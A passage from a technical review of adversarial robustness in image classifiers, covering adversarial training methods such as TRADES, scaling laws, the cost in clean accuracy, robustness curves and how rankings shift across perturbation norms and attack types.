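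Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set these records by adding MeanSparse to networks that others had already trained. MeanSparse replaces each internal signal that is close to its average with that average, and leaves other signals unchanged. This removes many of the small shifts that an adversarial perturbation causes, but it also makes the gradient zero near the average. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients. They ran their own adaptive attack only on a ResNet-18, not on the record CIFAR-10 network.

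The adaptive tests on RobustBench give reason for doubt, because they eliminated the gain from MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 record and on an older CIFAR-10 network. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 models with a larger pool of methods, but none was a MeanSparse network. Until someone runs adaptive tests on the other two records, the safer estimate of what adversarial training can do is the last column of the table, which puts the best CIFAR-10 model at about 74%.

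### TRADES and other changes to the loss

Seven years of work separate 44% from 74%. The table below gives some of the steps, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and under AutoAttack.

| Year | Main change | Network | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | WideResNet | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled real images | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Early stopping, no extra images | WideResNet-34-20 | 53.42% |
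| 2020 | Weight perturbation, with unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 60.04% |
| 2020 | Larger network, with extra images | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.88% |
| 2023 | Images from a better diffusion model | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| 2024 | More synthetic images, larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

Much of the early work changed the loss. Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images. In 2019, Zhang and others proposed TRADES, which starts from the observation that a model can fail on an image in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify that image correctly but change its answer somewhere in the box of allowed perturbations. The total failure rate is therefore a sum:

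robust error = clean error + boundary error

For the record CIFAR-10 model, the AutoAttack figures give a clean error of 6.4% and a boundary error of 18.3%, which add up to 24.7%. TRADES has a term for each part:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image x. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, to compare the model's outputs on x and on the perturbed image x′. The inner attack searches for the x′ that changes the output most, whether or not the output was right. The trainer chooses β, and a larger β makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean images.

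Suppose a model assigns "cat" a 90% probability on an unaltered image of a cat, and the attack lowers this to 60%, with "dog" getting the rest both times. The cross-entropy on the unaltered image is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the second term contributes 1.13, more than ten times as much as the first. Training therefore mostly pushes the two outputs to agree.

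In the comparison by Addepalli and colleagues, TRADES alone improves on PGD training by less than a point. Other losses, including MART, built on the same idea. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MART as giving more weight to misclassified examples.

### Robust overfitting and weight perturbation

An ordinary network can usually train for a long time without losing test accuracy. But Rice and others showed in 2020 that during adversarial training, accuracy on perturbed test images peaks, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falls, while accuracy on perturbed training images continues to rise. The network is memorising how to resist attacks on its particular training images. They called this robust overfitting, which is distinct from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training.

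The remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the weights from the peak. Rice and others found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the improvements reported for later methods. Croce and Hein measured 53.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the network from Rice and others, nine points more than for the one from Mądry and colleagues. The newer network is also much wider, so the gain is not due to early stopping alone.

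Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images. One training step works as follows.

1. Find a perturbed version of each image with PGD.
2. Shift the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those images most.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and update the original weights with that gradient.

A network that has memorised its training images tends to sit in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change in the weights undoes the fit. Weight perturbation favours wide valleys, which reduces the gap in performance between training and test images. Several entries in a list in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) use a WideResNet-28-10 and the same kind of extra data, so they can be compared fairly cleanly. Weight perturbation scored 60.04%,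 half a point more than the original method for using unlabelled images, and MART scored 56.29%.

Averaging the weights over many training steps also helps. In the same list, it raised one network's score from 61.56% to 62.54%. The paper says that, by 2021, a gain of one or two points under AutoAttack was enough to justify publishing a new defence.

Gains of this size are hard to interpret if the baseline is weak. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module that learns which channels of a network to turn down. During training, the module also computes a version with the same channels turned up, and the loss pushes the two versions apart. On a ResNet-18, the module raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Mehouachi and Jabari got 50.49%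 from a ResNet-18 with PGD training and no added module. The gap between the two baselines is about twice the module's gain.

The comparison by Gonçalves and colleagues also shows that measured progress can depend on the attack. Their module gained 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. An older module called CAS, which suppresses certain channels, gained 0.9 points under PGD and lost 0.9 under AutoAttack. These results suggest that part of the apparent improvement comes from making PGD less effective, so it would be worth testing the new module with an adaptive attack.

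### More images and larger networks

The largest gains came from additional training data. Carmon and others (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 images, used it to label a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and then trained a robust network on both sets. This network reached 59.53% robust accuracy, while a network of the same design that had pre-trained on other labelled images before learning CIFAR-10 reached 54.92%. Some of the automatic labels are wrong, but the network can still learn from the images where its answer should stay constant.

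Unlabelled photographs that resemble CIFAR-10 are in limited supply, so researchers began using generated ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures by gradually removing the noise. After training on CIFAR-10, it can produce as many new images of cats, trucks and the other classes as researchers need. Researchers before Bartoldson and colleagues had used up to 50 million such images. Between 2020 and 2023, the best score for a WideResNet-70-16 rose from 65.88%, with extra real images, to 70.69%, with images from a better diffusion model. Other details of the training also changed, so the images don't account for all of the 4.8-point gain.

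Synthetic images help even though the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 training images as the classifier. One likely reason is that they prevent memorisation. A network trained on 50 million different images has much less opportunity to overfit to any of them than one trained on 50,000 images a thousand times each.

Architectural changes other than size have improved robustness less on CIFAR-10. In 2023, Peng and others modified the WideResNet design and raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%. A 2021 design with about as many weights as a WideResNet-34-12 distributed width differently across its layers and scored 61.56%, 0.9 points more than the larger WideResNet-34-15.

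On ImageNet, newer architectures have mattered more. The early robust models were mostly ResNets, while the strongest now are transformers such as Swin-L and modern convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, often with weights from ordinary training on large datasets. The mean clean accuracy of the robust models in Bunzel's survey rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Robust accuracy has also risen. The ResNet-50 that De Jorge and others trained with FGSM had a robust accuracy of 25.86% under 50-step PGD at 4/255, while Swin-L has 59.56% at the same bound, even without MeanSparse and under a stronger attack. Part of that difference of over 33 points comes from better training rather than the architecture.

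### Scaling laws and the predicted plateau

To test how far more images and larger networks can improve robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators with Fréchet inception distances (FID) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero when they match.

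They then fitted a formula for the loss L of a network with N weights and D training images:

L = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^κ

A, B, E and the exponents are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The last term is the loss that remains with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Better images lower both the second and the last term. With perfect synthetic images, the FID is zero and the remaining loss is E.

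This limit corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Running that many operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s, the chips on which companies train large models. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations, so matching human accuracy would take nearly a billion times more computation. They conclude that progress has to come from better algorithms and architectures.

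The laws help to divide a given amount of computation between network size and number of images. With the poorest images, the best network size grows with the 0.73 power of computation and the best number of images with the 0.27 power. With ten times as much computation, the network should therefore be 5.4 times as large, but the number of images only 1.9 times as large. For one of the best generators, the exponents are 0.56 and 0.43, which means 3.6 times the size and 2.7 times the images. The optimum shifts towards more images because good images are more useful.

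Earlier record models were far from this optimum. Bartoldson and colleagues matched Wang and others' 2023 record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less at inference. With the same amount of training computation and a network one third the size, they exceeded that record by one percentage point.

The prediction of a plateau is less certain than the advice on budgets. The formula predicted the results for two generators left out of the fit, but their image quality was within the range of the others, whereas the plateau is far beyond any experiment. The prediction also assumes the same family of networks and the same TRADES-based training, and a new architecture could have a different E. The fit used accuracies under 40-step PGD with a margin loss, which are about one point higher than under AutoAttack, so the choice of attack adds little uncertainty.

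### When the perturbed image also fools people

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues also asked people to classify images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. One image labeled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to the participants. They estimate that people would classify about 90% of AutoAttack's images correctly and that the original label no longer fits the other 10% or so.

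RobustBench justified its choices of ε by saying that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the box. At 8/255, this evidently fails for some CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide and can be ambiguous even before they are perturbed. If all the invalid images are among the 26% on which the best model fails, then the model is clearly wrong on only about 16% of all the images.

Such images have become more common because networks have improved. An attack can fool an ordinary network by adding patterns that people do not notice. A robust network ignores many of these patterns, so the attack has to make a horse, for example, look more like another animal. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and others, who found that images made to fool robust networks fool people more often.

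The two 90% figures support each other, but they are different kinds of limit. A network could in principle score above 90% on the benchmark by keeping the original label even on images that people would label differently. Those answers would count as robust by definition, although people would judge them wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore want attacks that produce only valid images, which would make 100% a sensible target again.

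### Later scaling studies and research by AI agents

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied how the amount of training data affects robustness in 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered images in ways that included overlaying geometric masks, pasting in objects, adding noise and changing the artistic style, then measured the share of correctly classified images that the models misclassified after alteration. None of the alterations was an L-infinity attack or used the model's gradients.

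This share fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, moving from the smallest dataset to one about 18,000 times larger, the largest, would lower the share by 13.5 points, about as much as making the model ten times larger. The two effects are hard to separate because the larger models also tended to be trained on more data. Careful selection of images also mattered. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest error share, 10.3%, and models trained on 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it.

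These results agree with Bartoldson and colleagues' findings that scale helps and image quality matters. They provide little evidence about worst-case robustness, because the mask is fixed, not chosen to exploit a model's weak points.

Language-model agents can now try to improve training procedures. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives them 140 research tasks in machine learning, including robust training. The agent receives working code and at least three methods by human researchers, and it may change only the component under study. The benchmark fixes the length of training and limits the number of weights. It tests each new method in at least three settings and combines the scores so that success in one cannot make up for failure in another. Matching the best human method gives a score of 0.5.

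Across all the tasks, the agents were far from reliably beating human methods, and they were better at tuning than at inventing. This may not hold for robust training in particular, and the five models that Lyu and colleagues ran on the full set, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, now have stronger successors. Robust training is also a hard case because the rules forbid larger networks, which have brought some of the biggest gains on CIFAR-10. That leaves the agent to look for improvements like TRADES and weight perturbation, which added about a point each.

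### The cost in clean accuracy

A paper on a new defence usually compares its clean accuracy with that of earlier defences, so a reader who sees 87% may not know that an ordinary network of the same design reaches 96%. Bunzel's VanillaBench compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same design. The table gives the mean gaps, in percentage points, for 166 of these models and leaves out the 20 from a track for the L2 norm.

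| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of robust models | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 66.61% | 73.12% |
| Gap to the best standard model | 12.01 | 29.47 | 17.88 |
| Gap to the median standard model | 11.41 | 24.34 | 9.48 |
| Gap to a standard model of matching architecture | 7.59 | 17.47 | 8.52 |
| The same, exact matches only | 7.92 | 13.96 | 8.52 |

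On ImageNet, the accuracy gap between standard and robust models changes by a factor of two depending on which standard model is the baseline. The best standard model reaches 91.00%, but its architecture and training data differ from those of the robust models, so only part of the 17.88-point gap is due to adversarial training. Bunzel also computed the gaps without standard models that use extra data, but the best ImageNet figure remained 91.00%. That figure belongs to CoCa, which learned from billions of images outside ImageNet, so the extra-data label, which Bunzel took from a public leaderboard, is evidently unreliable.

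Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models misclassify about 12.5% of unaltered images, roughly two and a half times the error rate of about 5% for the same architectures trained without it.

For many robust models, nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, so Bunzel uses the accuracy of a related network instead. These proxies account for 94 of the 184 matches across all tracks. On CIFAR-10, they make little difference to the mean drop in accuracy, but they can mislead for single models. For example, the proxy for a WideResNet-70-16 is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, whose accuracy is 95.34%. That is lower than the 96.0% of a WideResNet-28-10, so the drop calculated for the WideResNet-70-16 is probably too small.

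The CIFAR-100 proxies appear to contain an error. Bunzel lists the record model's accuracy, 75.13%, as 20.21 points below its proxy's. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the WideResNet-40-8. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, 5.6 points above the record model. The mean loss of 17.47 points is therefore too high. The figure for exact matches, 13.96 points, avoids this problem but covers only ten models. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but Bunzel chose baselines with an older training recipe. This may understate the loss of accuracy, and it may explain why one robust model scored 0.39 points higher than its counterpart.

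The most robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models average 93.65% on these images, 5.85 points below the best standard model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.94%, 4.56 points below the median standard model that uses no extra data and 13.06 points below the best one.

Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 95.1% of unaltered images and no attacked ones, while a robust model correctly classifies 87.5% and 53.4%, the averages in Bunzel's survey. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if more than 12% of the images are attacked. The threshold would be far lower for a system in which a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary error.

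### Is the cost inevitable?

Tsipras and others argued in 2019 that making a classifier robust inherently involves losing some accuracy. Their argument uses an artificial problem, which can be pictured as telling cats from dogs. Each image has one strong signal, such as the animal's shape, that indicates the right class 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak signals, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs.

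A single weak signal is almost useless, but the average of the weak signals has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it lies on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on this average. An attacker who can change each signal by up to 0.06 can't affect the shape, but can give a cat the weak signals of a dog, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the shape is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

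No classifier can have both advantages. An attacked cat has the shape of a cat and the weak signals of a dog, and so does an ordinary dog with a misleading shape. To exceed 95% on unaltered images, a classifier has to call at least some of these images dogs, and it then gets the attacked cats wrong. Tsipras and others turned this into a bound. If the strong signal is right with probability p and the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

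robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that classifies 99% of unaltered images correctly can classify at most 19% of attacked ones correctly. More training data would not raise this limit, because it holds even for a classifier built from the exact distribution of the images.

The bound depends on the attacker being able to make a cat indistinguishable from some ordinary dogs. At 8/255, an attacker mostly cannot do this with real images, since people can still recognise about 90% of them after an attack. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images therefore exists, and the difficulty is finding it with the available data and training methods.

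Robust and clean accuracy have risen together over the past few years, which supports this reply. If the trade-off between them were fixed, robust accuracy could rise only as clean accuracy fell.

| CIFAR-10 model | Extra images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and others, 2020 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Carmon and others, 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
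| Record model with MeanSparse, 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained models and an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 96.0%, has shrunk from 10.7 points to 2.4. This comparison is not quite fair, because the ordinary network is smaller and was trained without extra images. Training an ordinary WideResNet-94-16 on the same 300 million images would show how much clean accuracy adversarial training still loses. Bunzel identifies the lack of such baselines for the largest architectures as a gap to fill.

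Pang and others (2022) attribute part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness to how robustness is defined. Standard adversarial training trains a model to give the same output everywhere in the box, even where the image has become less like its original class. They argue that the output should be allowed to change as the true class probabilities change, and that accuracy and robustness are then compatible. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are the extreme case, in which the true class changes within the box.

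Two recent methods try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy without more data. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust and an ordinary classifier, has the highest clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey, about 95.2%. But its robust accuracy under the adaptive evaluation is four points below that of the strongest network without MeanSparse, so it seems to improve the trade-off rather than end it. Luo and colleagues attribute the trade-off to misleading backgrounds, as when a network recognises a ship by the water around it. Their method estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads and corrects the training signal accordingly. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than comparable methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

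## What does a score at one perturbation size leave out?

Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 sorts images into passes and failures. An image that the model misclassifies after a change of 1/255 counts the same as one that fails only at 7.9/255. The robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε, keeps this information. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) gave an early formal definition. Write d(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify image x, and set it to zero if the model already gets the unaltered image wrong. Then

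ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

The curve starts at the clean accuracy and can only fall as ε grows.

### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD and Auto-PGD search a box of fixed size, so they need a separate run for every ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for d(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on x. After one run per image, the evaluator can find the accuracy at any ε by counting the images whose distance exceeds ε. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is a minimum-norm attack.

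*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, a faster minimum-norm attack that adjusts the limit on perturbation size as it runs.

1. Until it finds an error, FMN estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the margin and the gradient, as FAB does, and sets ε to that estimate.
2. It takes a gradient step on the margin and clips the result to the current box and the valid pixel range.
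3. If the model misclassifies the new image, FMN keeps the perturbation if it is the smallest so far and shrinks the box by a small percentage.
4. If the model classifies the image correctly after an earlier error, FMN enlarges the box by a small percentage.
5. These percentages fall during the run, so the box settles close to the decision boundary.

As with any attack, the measured curve is only an upper bound on the true one.

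### When two curves cross

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on five images and finds these smallest perturbations, in units of 1/255.

| Model | Smallest perturbations | Accuracy at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 7, 9, 10, 11 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 1, 3, 7, 15, 20 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Model A is better at 4/255 and 8/255, and model B is better at 12/255. The area under each curve equals the average distance, which is 7.8 for A and 9.2 for B, so B ranks first by area.

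Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove a general version of this in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. For any two separate sets of ε values, there is a data distribution with two classifiers such that one is more robust at every value in the first set and the other is more robust at every value in the second. They also found real models whose robustness ranking changes with ε. The table gives the robust accuracy of small CIFAR-10 networks under PGD.

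| ε | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Wide-margin penalty with adversarial training | Wide-margin penalty for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at ε = 1/255 and last at ε = 8/255. These networks have only two convolutional layers, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Still, a researcher reporting a single ε could have made either of two methods rank first by choosing which ε to report. Of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one ε.

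A score at the training ε can also overstate a model's robustness. On two datasets of small grayscale images, Risse and colleagues found that the curve of robustness against perturbation size changed slope at about the ε used in training. Training may have pushed the decision boundary only just past that distance.

Some crossings between robustness curves don't matter in practice. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues found that a TRADES model beat a PGD-trained one at ε = 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. The larger value is about 38/255, nearly five times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, so the result doesn't cast doubt on the ranking at that bound.

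### The "Adversarial Frontiers" study

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues measured whole curves for 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. They did this for the L-infinity, L2, L1 (the sum of all changes) and L0 (the number of changes) norms.

Their pool had seven minimum-norm attacks, three of which can work under L-infinity: FMN, PDPGD, and a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD that they built for the study. Each attack ran for 500 steps, which is 1,000 queries because each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Most also ran from five random starting points, and all ran against the nine most likely wrong classes.

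Running the whole pool of attacks on every new model would take too much computation, so Scionis and colleagues selected smaller ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the queries that bring the largest improvement per query. They chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on the other 13. The largest L-infinity ensemble uses 7,500 queries for Auto-PGD, 3,500 for PDPGD and 1,000 for FMN.

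The study scores attacks with an index from Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *AttackBench*. They had compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under equal query limits, and found five programming errors and different results from different versions of the same attack. The index takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and calls the resulting curve the attack frontier. If c is the clean accuracy and ε₀ the point where the frontier reaches zero, then

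attack index = (c · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

with both areas measured up to ε₀. Suppose the distances for model A above are the frontier, so ε₀ is 11 and the area is 7.8. A weaker attack finds 8 instead of 7 on one image and 12 instead of 11 on another. Its area up to ε₀ is 8.0, so it scores 3.0/3.2, or 94%.

A similar index ranks the defences. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves, then divide each model's area by the area under this defence frontier. For models A and B, the frontier distances are 2, 7, 9, 15 and 20, and average 10.6. Model A scores 74% and model B 87%. With this index, the evaluator doesn't have to choose one ε, but every ε up to the end of the frontier gets the same weight. Model B scores higher because it still classifies two images correctly under changes far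 beyond the usual bound.

On the 13 held-out models, the largest ensemble averaged 99.57% on the attack index under L-infinity and matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of them. Small differences are uncertain because Scionis and colleagues had to interpolate AutoAttack's curve from ten values of ε. At the standard bounds, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The ensemble left models with 0.2 points more accuracy on average and matched or beat AutoAttack on only five. Under L2 and L1, the ensemble was stronger by 1.5 and 0.6 points. Its main advantage for L-infinity is therefore that it gives the whole curve with a fixed amount of computation. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so the ensembles are unsuitable for testing defences that mask gradients.

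### How much rankings change under L-infinity

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten values of ε. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking. Yet Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of L-infinity curves that crosses beyond the standard bound. Much of the movement probably happens at smaller ε, where ranking by robust accuracy is close to ranking by clean accuracy.

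The area scores suggest a few more late crossings. The CIFAR-10 model with the largest area is third at 8/255, and the ImageNet model that leads at 4/255 is fourth by area. Both changes would be hard to explain if the curves crossed only at small ε. The changes are modest, though. None of the 17 CIFAR-10 models with any accuracy left at 8/255 moves more than two places when ranked by area instead, and the ImageNet leader at 4/255 is ahead by only 0.1 points, or one image in 1,000.

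Under L-infinity, the standard bound gives roughly the right order for current models but cannot separate models with similar robustness. Under L2, the order is much less stable, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

### Other norms

Changing the norm affects the results far more than changing ε does. The table shows five CIFAR-10 models from the same study under its largest ensemble.

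| Trained against | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 58.5% | 65.6% | 11.7% |
| L-infinity (ResNet-18) | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| L2 (ResNet-18) | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| L1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three norms | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

The first model is 58.6% accurate under AutoAttack at the L-infinity bound, but only 11% to 12% accurate under L1, depending on the attack. Of the two ResNet-18 models, which come from the same researchers, the one trained against L2 instead of L-infinity scored 13 points lower under L-infinity and 39 points higher under L1.

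The L-infinity attacker can make a larger total change than the L1 attacker. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 adds up to about 96, eight times the L1 limit of 12. An L1 attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each value by only 1/255, but one who concentrated it on four pixels could turn them from black to white, which the L-infinity limit does not allow.

L1 attacks on ordinary models do not need to concentrate their changes in a few pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the change to each value while keeping the L1 budget fixed. In 18 tests on ordinary models, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under limits of 32/255 or less. Results varied more on adversarially trained models, possibly because L-infinity training blocks attacks that spread small changes over many pixels and leaves only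 the concentrated ones.

Dong and colleagues concluded that robustness from adversarial training carries over to L2, and the 65% in the table is consistent with this. But the result depends on the L2 bound. On CIFAR-10, the L2 bound of 0.5 is only 29% of the L2 distance from an image to a corner of its L-infinity box. On ImageNet, the study's L2 bound of 3.0 is about 49% of that distance for 224 × 224 images, and the model that scores highest at 4/255 falls from 54.1% under L-infinity to 15.5% under L2.

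### Warping, weather and patches

Some changes that people hardly notice are large in every norm. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel turns black into white along a sharp edge, which is a change of 1.0 under L-infinity. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests whether L-infinity training helps against kinds of change that were not used in training. The six attacks are L1, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, and fog, snow and striped noise whose patterns the attacker optimises. For each attack, a model's score is its total accuracy over six strengths, as a percentage of the total achieved by training directly against that attack. The models in the table classify 100 ImageNet classes.

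| Training ε (0–255 scale) | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Some L-infinity training triples the score on unseen attacks. Increasing the training ε beyond 8 raises the L-infinity score up to a point but lowers the score on unseen attacks. Choosing a model by its L-infinity score would favor the one trained at ε = 16, although the one trained at ε = 4 is better against unseen attacks and more accurate on unaltered images.

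Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 706 robust models in *OODRobustBench*. Their unseen attacks were L-infinity at a larger ε, L2, colour shifts, small spatial distortions, and two attacks that limit a learned measure of visual difference. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest standard score fell from 70.7% to an average of 35.8% under these attacks. A model ranked 70th fell less, from 53.8% to 46.2%. Across all the models, robustness within a norm poorly predicted robustness to the other kinds of change.

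The standard score was a better guide to robustness when the images changed but the attack stayed the same. Li and colleagues tested models on newly collected photographs and on blurred, noisy or foggy ones. CIFAR-10 models lost 18 points on average, but those with higher standard scores generally still did better. Croce and colleagues had already found the same positive correlation on variants of CIFAR-10.

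Worst-case results are much lower than averages. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. A score of 100 means that a defence does as well as a ResNet-18 trained against the same attack. The best average was 67.8, but the best worst-case score was 3.3, and every defence did worse than random guessing against at least one attack. Spatial attacks were generally the hardest. The highest score against elastic warping was 38.5, from a defence that used L-infinity training. Extra synthetic images, which have greatly improved L-infinity robustness, raised the average but not the worst case.

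An adversarial patch can change the pixels in a small area by any amount, as can many of the trigger patterns that backdoor attackers plant. Kang and colleagues cite attacks that used patches on stop signs and attacks that used altered spectacle frames to fool face recognition. Of the norms above, L0 most closely describes a patch, although an L0 attacker may scatter the changed pixels across the image. In the study by Scionis and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 model with the best L-infinity curve ranked 13th of 20 under L0. The best CIFAR-10 model under L0, which had trained against L0 attacks, had zero accuracy at the L-infinity bound. On ImageNet, where every model had trained against L-infinity attacks, the two rankings were much more alike, and the same four models led both.

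### Classes and sampling error

A single score also averages over classes. A CIFAR-10 model with 75% robust accuracy on nine classes and 25% on the tenth scores 70% overall, the same as a model with 70% on every class. Attacks on images from the tenth class succeed three times as often as attacks on images from the other nine.

Test sets are finite, so the score itself is uncertain. If a model is robust on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

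1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 70% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is ±0.9 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images and ±2.8 points on a random subset of 1,000. Scores for single classes are less certain because they are based on fewer images. At the same accuracy, the margin for one class is ±2.8 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images per class, and ±9 points on the subset, which has only about 100. On ImageNet, which has 50 validation images per class, it is ±13 points.

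Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than using a separate sample for each, because an image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, model A alone withstands the attack on 60 and model B alone on 40. Model A leads by 2.0 points, with a margin of error just under 2.0. With separate samples, the margin would be about 4. Papers that report gains of a point or less on 1,000 images should therefore include the number of images on which only one model withstands the attack. These margins cover only the choice of test images. Retraining with another random seed can also change the score.

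### The case for a fixed bound

Kang and colleagues argue that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a small norm. Their example is online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. Such an attacker can use any change that works, including a visible one, and will switch methods when a defence appears. A norm is also not a good measure of what people notice, as the one-pixel shift shows. On this view, a rising score at 8/255 may reflect progress against a kind of attack that few attackers use.

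The main argument for a fixed bound is that it makes a claim precise. "Correct for every change of up to 8/255" specifies exactly which images are allowed, so a single counterexample refutes it and a verifier can sometimes prove it. Nobody can test "correct for every change that a person would overlook" in the same way. A fixed bound also keeps results comparable over time, so researchers can measure how far robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen since 2017. Results from broader tests are harder to compare because their averages depend on which attacks they include and how strong those attacks are. For example, Kang and colleagues show that a model trained against L2 perturbations seems to resist elastic warping at low strengths but fails at higher ones.

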